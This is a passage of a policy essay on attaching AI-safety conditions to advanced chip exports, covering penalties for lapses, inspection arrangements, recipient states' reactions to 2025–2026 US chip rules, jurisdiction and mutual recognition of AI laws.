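Once a data center has its chips, the supplier government can still refuse it new ones, which the operator will need if it wants to keep up with its rivals. The government can also fine the operator. The maximum civil fine under US export law is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a sale of 20,000 chips at $25,000 each, the maximum would be $1 billion. A large fine would be difficult to collect from a company with no American assets, unless payment were a condition of further sales.

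Refusing spare parts would have little effect at first. At the 0.45% annual failure rate mentioned earlier, an operator with 20,000 chips would lose about 90 in the first year. Other components fail too, but the data center could run for years by taking parts from idle machines.

Ending software support might hurt operators sooner, because they depend on updates to run new models efficiently. But it could also cut off security updates, making it easier for thieves to steal the model weights that the supplier wanted to protect.

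US rules already contain a much harsher measure, a ban on dealing with a chip after a known violation, which covers servicing and even using it. If this ban were applied literally to an operator that filed an incident report a day late, it could shut down computing for a hospital as well as for the developer. A license with safety conditions should therefore exempt minor lapses from the ban.

BIS has milder tools for ordinary export violations. In fiscal 2025 it sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, compared with 29 orders denying export privileges to people or companies convicted of crimes. A supplier could adapt this range of penalties to safety lapses:

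| Lapse | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A complete incident report arrives a week late | Warning letter |
| The developer skips a required test but has not released the model | Hold new chips until it completes the test |
| The developer releases the model without the test | Hold new chips, require an outside evaluation and reduce the next order |
| The developer falsifies a test or hides a serious incident | Suspend all new shipments to the developer and to operators that continue serving it |

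A hold is easy to scale because its cost grows with each day. If an operator could rent out chips for $2 an hour each, a 30-day hold on 10,000 of them would cost it $14.4 million in revenue, and a three-day hold would cost $1.44 million. A hold works only against a company with an order pending, so it would be weakest just after a large delivery. A supplier could keep some leverage by delivering large orders in several parts.

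These penalties will influence a company only if it expects good conduct to be rewarded. In September 2025 BIS revoked validated end-user status for factories in China. It described this as closing a loophole that had let Korean and Taiwanese owners import equipment without a license, not as punishment for breaking the program's rules. A supplier may have good reasons for such a change, but a buyer has less reason to spend money on keeping its promises if it could lose its status anyway.

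### One inspector or two?

If the work were divided, BIS would count chips, screen customers and check computing records. A separate safety body would receive training notices and incident reports, arrange evaluations and decide whether the developer had met its safety conditions. It would tell BIS its decision without giving BIS access to the model.

The alternative is to make one agency responsible for everything. A single inspector would need only one visit and have all the evidence in one place. Suppose the computing records show that a customer used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for training, but the customer never gave notice of a large run. One inspector would spot the contradiction. If BIS had the computing records and the safety body had the notices, both might miss it. To prevent that, BIS would have to send the safety body each large customer's name and total every quarter, and the two would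 need a deadline for resolving differences.

Having a single inspector also makes it harder for a company to use one agency as an excuse for not answering to another. With two inspectors, a developer could tell the safety body that export rules prevented it from sharing a file, and tell BIS that the safety body had already approved its work. The license should name the body that decides each question.

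The case for dividing the work is that no existing agency can do all of it well. If BIS did it alone, it would have to build a testing staff while its enforcement unit is already overloaded, and recipients would have to show unreleased models to an agency that promotes their American competitors. If BIS overlooked a breach to protect an important sale, nobody else would have the evidence to object. If the work were divided, BIS could still approve the sale, but another body would have recorded the breach.

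If the work is divided and the safety body belongs to the recipient state, that body might approve a national company's dangerous model, and BIS would have no test results of its own. The supplier government should therefore be able to request a limited number of second evaluations each year from an institute in a third country that both governments accept. The institute would share only its conclusions. If a model failed the second evaluation, BIS could hold shipments even if the local regulator objected.

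For the largest buyers, the divided arrangement is better as long as it includes the data exchange and the second evaluation. It could start with a local regulator and an outside evaluator, and an international agency could take over the evaluator's role if governments create one. Having CAISI do the safety work would be quicker to arrange, but the inspectors would be less independent because both would answer to the commerce secretary. A buyer of a few thousand chips, with no safety conditions beyond a ban on weapons work, needs only the chip inspector.

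## Would recipient states accept conditions on their AI conduct?

A recipient state has to agree before foreign inspectors can enter a data center or its own regulator can take on new duties. No supplier state has publicly asked another government to require AI testing in return for chips, so the evidence on how governments would respond is indirect. It comes mainly from their reactions to US chip rules, most of which are meant to prevent diversion.

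A government might object that a supplier has no legal jurisdiction over what companies do in another country. It might accept the legal basis but still refuse to let a foreign government oversee its AI policy. Or it might consider the condition unfair because the supplier does not impose the same duty at home. These objections need different answers. For example, a treaty could settle jurisdiction, but the duty would still be unfair if American developers were exempt from it.

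### Jurisdiction and consent

International law lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its own citizens and companies abroad. Neither basis covers a Malaysian company that trains a model in Malaysia for the United States to regulate. Many states also claim jurisdiction over foreign acts that have substantial effects at home, such as price-fixing, or that threaten their security, such as counterfeiting their currency. The United States could argue that a model capable of helping someone make a pathogen threatens Americans, but that effect is only a possibility until someone misuses the model.

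American export law relies on the claim that US jurisdiction follows American goods and technology wherever they go. European governments rejected this claim in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, replied that goods and technology have no nationality. Britain and France ordered companies to honor their contracts. The administration dropped the restrictions within five months but kept the legal claim, and today's chip rules depend on it.

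The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws that apply beyond their own country's borders, and lets companies sue for losses those laws cause. It covers US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, not chip controls. The statute has had limited success even against sanctions. After the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market mattered more to them. If the EU extended the statute to a safety condition on chips, European operators would have to choose between breaking EU law and losing their chip supply.

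The usual reply to the legal objection is that the buyer consents. A seller can put almost any lawful term in a contract, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to buy. The European Community also answered this argument in 1982, saying that a government that systematically encourages such terms misuses freedom of contract to get around the limits on its own jurisdiction.

A company can promise to test its own models, but it cannot waive its customers' privacy rights or exempt itself from national law. If Malaysian law forbids an operator to hand over certain records, signing an American license does not make the transfer legal. A condition that depends on the host government's powers needs that government's agreement as well as the company's.

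### Can a buyer consent when there is hardly another seller?

A state that signed a chip agreement because it had no other good supplier would find it hard to have the agreement declared void for coercion. International law voids a treaty obtained through the threat or use of force. When governments negotiated that rule in the 1960s, many developing countries wanted it to cover economic pressure too, but they got only a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

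Whether the bargain is fair depends partly on timing. An operator can walk away from a testing duty before it builds its data center, but not easily after it has spent $500 million on 20,000 chips and written its software for them. When BIS gave existing data centers 90 days to get a license in November 2026, it was using its legal power over the chips and could not claim that the operators had agreed to the new rule when they bought them. A supplier can more credibly claim that buyers consented to a conduct condition if it states the condition before the sale and leaves it unchanged for chips already delivered.

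A supplier also has a stronger claim to impose a condition that concerns the goods it supplied. It can ask for tests of models trained on the exported chips because it made that work possible, but extending the duty to every model in the country would use the chips as leverage over work to which it contributed nothing. Schemes such as Belfield's, which would regulate a state's whole frontier AI industry, therefore need an agreement between governments.

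International trade law could also be an obstacle, because it generally forbids export restrictions, with exceptions for a state's essential security interests and for measures necessary to protect human life. A ban on supplying a rival's military fits the security exception more easily than a duty to test a commercial model does. Still, a complaint would probably have little effect. China challenged the US chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but the organization's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since 2019, so a state that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

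### Reactions to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put only ten of the EU's 27 members in its top tier. The day it was published, two members of the European Commission expressed concern and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Poland and Portugal were among the countries left out. A German company could therefore have bought chips freely while a Polish competitor in the same single market faced a limit.

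Under the rule, most middle-tier countries could each have imported up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if their governments signed an agreement with the United States. The rule did not mention a way for them to move into the top tier. The Carnegie Endowment recommended saying openly that promotion was possible, partly to avoid the impression that the policy would permanently exclude the Global South.

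The Commission, India and Israel complained about their rank and the limits on supply. Their complaints are weak evidence about whether states would accept conduct conditions, because the rule contained few such conditions. But they show that even friendly governments resent a system that ranks countries without telling them how to improve their position.

The Gulf states accepted demanding security terms, including limits on whose equipment they could install, but reaching agreement took time. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Biden administration spent months helping to arrange a deal between Microsoft and G42, and never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the UAE government.

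### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021. Two days after BIS announced the November rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply and that the rule would give investors "clear direction," according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari planned to inform all 117 approved data-center projects of the requirements once Washington had clarified them. But Malaysia had received no evidence that any tenant had illegally re-exported chips, and Johari would not accuse companies without it.

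By December 1 the minister was more critical. AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rule because it had no proper records of who was importing the chips, so it had asked the United States for a list. Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship advanced American chips since July 2025, but these permits only record chips that leave the country legally and don't track imports.

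The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would not agree to conditions that stopped China or any other country from investing and producing chips there. The rule's published terms do not forbid such investment, so Anwar was setting a limit in advance, though Malaysia was willing to stop smugglers.

Singapore took a similar position. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help US officials check how companies in Singapore used their chips, and said companies should obey other countries' export requirements. But he said Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' controls (AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026)). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met BIS head Kessler on November 17, and the two governments agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued access to advanced US chips (CNA's *Arrangements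 in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026)).

Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reported that Singapore's home affairs ministry had also complained, saying the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. Malaysia and Singapore both wanted more information from the United States, which was asking them to act. The United States could provide much of it with little effort, since BIS already holds export records.

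Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to become a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely, while Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect them (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without the expected chips.

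Brazil's government was assessing how a US rule restricting chip exports would affect its imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026) explained in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the rule could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and the private data centers it encourages through a program called Redata. The rule lets Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria, Queiroz noted, but is not an embargo. Brazil's government would therefore need US approval before it could receive its supercomputer.

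Only China openly attacked the legal basis. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China is the target of the rule, so its reaction is weak evidence of how a buyer with no such conflict would respond. But its threat puts pressure on governments that trade heavily with both countries.

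The four Southeast Asian governments made their statements within about two weeks of the rule, when their companies needed American licenses, so the governments may be less content in private. None of these public responses rejected the aim of preventing diversion, and none addressed a duty to test models or report accidents, because the rule imposes none.

### Which kind of condition provokes which objection?

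Terms meant to prevent diversion can also threaten a recipient's sovereignty. In its analysis of the withdrawn March 2026 draft, Fudan University argued that visits by American officials, who might inspect servers and read operating logs, would turn data centers in other countries into American "enclaves." It gave the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 Nvidia chips and would have faced American scrutiny at its European sites. A European government could share this worry, although a Chinese university has reason to encourage it.

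| Objection | Conditions to prevent diversion | Conditions on AI conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | The US claim over re-exports is old, and companies usually comply | The supplier would regulate a foreign company's work in its own country |
| Political | Strongest when foreign officials inspect sites or a rule limits Chinese investment | Strongest when a foreign agency decides whether a company may release its model |
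| Fairness | American-owned operators are exempt from the five-country license | The United States has no equivalent federal duty to test models |

The political objection to a conduct condition depends heavily on who makes the decisions. A recipient state that has to publish a safety framework remains in charge of its AI policy, whereas having to get BIS's approval before release would give that control to another government, even if BIS never refused.

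### What would make conduct conditions easier to accept?

**Equal duties at home.** In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening controls on American technology companies. A recipient state could object to an American testing requirement on the same grounds. The United States would have a better reply if Congress passed a federal law holding American companies to the same requirement. Until then, it could base the requirement on California's law, though a foreign government might point out that Congress could override that law.

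Malaysia and Singapore were willing to help against smuggling but would not give up some powers. A safety condition could respect a similar boundary by covering only mass-casualty dangers and leaving out political speech and foreign investment, on which governments legitimately differ.

**Guaranteed supply.** A recipient permanently gives up some freedom in return for chips that the supplier may later withhold. Chatham House warned in April 2026 that American unpredictability gave other countries reason to avoid depending on AI systems they do not control. The worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 two months later reinforced that warning. According to Fudan University, Congress has also considered the GAIN AI Act, which would bar exports of powerful chips until American demand had been met, so even a buyer that complied fully could have to wait. To make its offer credible, the supplier could promise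 to decide on licenses by a fixed date and to withhold chips from a compliant buyer only in a declared emergency.

One US program offers more than permission to buy chips. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose export packages that combine hardware, models, security and applications. These packages could help a country with few AI specialists. But a country that buys everything from one supplier has more to lose if relations deteriorate, so a larger package does not replace a promise of continued supply.

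**Joint standards.** Governments accept a rule more easily if they helped to write it. Teo compared AI safety with aviation, in which manufacturers, airlines and international bodies share responsibility. He also cited a proposal from Singapore, Norway and Finland on matters such as reporting safety incidents. Singapore also signed a statement with Australia about cooperating on AI governance and keeping AI under human control (Xinhua's *Australia, Singapore to deepen cooperation on AI, essential supplies* (2026)). On December 1 the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, Jacob Helberg, said he wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centers. The two governments could widen that invitation to cover incident reports.

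Joint standards would also save officials' time. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that the State and Commerce Departments could negotiate dozens of separate chip deals. Separate testing rules for each deal would add to that work, and governments would ask why their neighbors got easier terms.

### Could a recipient's own law count instead?

Instead of dictating the details, a supplier could accept a recipient's law as equivalent to its own standard. Singapore has done some of the preparatory work. It has compared its AI governance framework with China's, and its AI Verify testing framework with the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Yew 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). Such comparisons can help companies avoid duplicating work, but they do not oblige either government to accept the other's checks.

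The EU has tested full recognition in data protection. Its law restricts sending personal data abroad, but the European Commission can declare another country's protection adequate, and companies may then send data there without further safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that "adequate" protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's, though the other country can use different methods to provide it. The Commission examines the country's laws, regulators and courts, and must review its decision at least every four years.

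In January 2019, the EU and Japan recognized each other's data protection systems. Japan had agreed to apply stricter rules to personal data from Europe, and Japanese authorities enforce those rules. An AI arrangement could work the same way. A developer in Singapore would test its models under Singaporean law and report to a Singaporean regulator, while the United States would check periodically that the system worked. The recipient would keep control of enforcement, and the supplier would need few inspectors.

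However, recognition is slow and can end abruptly. Since 2000 the Commission has recognized fewer than 20 countries and territories. The Court of Justice struck down its arrangement with the United States in 2015 and the replacement in 2020, both times because of American surveillance law. More than 5,300 companies had joined the second arrangement, and they lost it with no grace period, although they could not change the law at fault. American critics also complained that the EU was judging American intelligence agencies by standards it could not fully apply to its own members' agencies.

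A chip supplier could respond to these problems by assessing each duty separately, so that a country with good incident reporting but weak testing would still receive recognition for its reporting. It could also give a year's notice before withdrawing recognition, except in an emergency, and let companies keep buying chips during that year if they accepted the supplier's conditions directly.

### What could a state do if it refused?

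China's Huawei is the main alternative to US chip suppliers and could fill a modest order, but buying from it is politically risky. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. BIS had warned that month that using these chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei may have made them with American technology.

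The cost of safety testing alone would rarely justify switching to Chinese chips. Suppose a buyer spends $500 million on American chips and $5 million a year for four years on the required testing. The testing would total $20 million, or 4% of the price of the chips. If Chinese hardware for the same work cost 10% more, a buyer who switched would spend an extra $50 million to save $20 million. These figures are illustrative, but a government that refused a testing requirement on such terms would probably be doing so to protect its independence.

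None of the five listed countries threatened to replace American chips with Chinese ones in its reported official responses to the November rule. According to Yew, Singapore's prime minister expected some division in sensitive, high-end technology but wanted countries to remain free to use American and Chinese products in other areas. Singapore already hosts trials of Chinese self-driving cars and expects an American service in 2028. Many governments would probably prefer to buy from both countries, so a condition that forced them to choose would meet more resistance than one that applied to any developer using American chips.

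A developer in Malaysia can rent computing power from an American cloud company there without importing chips. This may become easier than renting from a Malaysian operator, because American-owned data centers are exempt from the five-country license. But the developer would still depend on the United States, and the cloud company could put the same safety duties in its rental contract. Gomes cites figures showing that China and the United States together host 49 cloud regions with AI processors, while the rest of the world has 52. Chatham House notes that American and Chinese companies dominate the infrastructure, so ownership is more concentrated than location. A state that rents to avoid one country's conditions will often end up with a supplier from the other.

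A state that mainly wants to use AI can download an open-weight model. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes cites. A model at that level may be enough for translation or routine government services. But Gomes warns that a state that gets cheap access through a foreign provider depends on that provider instead of on chips.

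The threat to withhold chips therefore remains strongest against states that want to train advanced models, such as the UAE. But recipients also have some leverage, because American companies need foreign customers and electricity. The Carnegie Endowment named Australia, Canada and Norway as allies whose power supplies could help American companies expand. A country that hosts American data centers could ask for recognition of its AI laws in return.

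### Are safety conditions easier to accept than security conditions?

Conditions on AI conduct are arguably easier for recipient states to accept than conditions against diversion. A ban on serving Chinese customers mainly protects the United States, while the host country loses business and risks retaliation from Beijing. Testing whether AI models help users make biological weapons also protects the host country's own public. The same test can apply to American, Chinese and local developers, so accepting it need not mean taking a side. Singapore and China are very unlikely to agree on a joint plan to keep American chips out of China, but in November 2026, within days of the new chip rule, they discussed international coordination on AI safety and welcomed the comparison of their governance frameworks.

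But a government that wants this protection can pass its own law, so an American condition changes something only if the government would otherwise have done less. Such a government may have judged that the danger was small, that most of the benefit would go to people abroad, or that testing would hold back a national company. Each of these is also a reason to resist the condition.

A shared condition can still help a government that favors safety rules but fears acting alone. If Malaysia required expensive tests and Thailand did not, a developer might move to Thailand. If both countries had to require the same tests to buy American chips, the developer could not avoid them by moving there. This argument is strongest for rules that governments already want and weakest where a state owns the company that would have to comply.

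Singapore is more likely than most recipients to accept conditions on its AI conduct, because it depends on its reputation as a trusted business hub and already supports international incident reporting. In October 2026 it also agreed with Anthropic to hold technical exchanges on AI safety. The United States could propose a reciprocal duty to report serious AI incidents in the access arrangements the two governments are already discussing. If Singapore refused even a reporting duty, a supplier would have little reason to expect larger or more independent buyers to accept testing before release.
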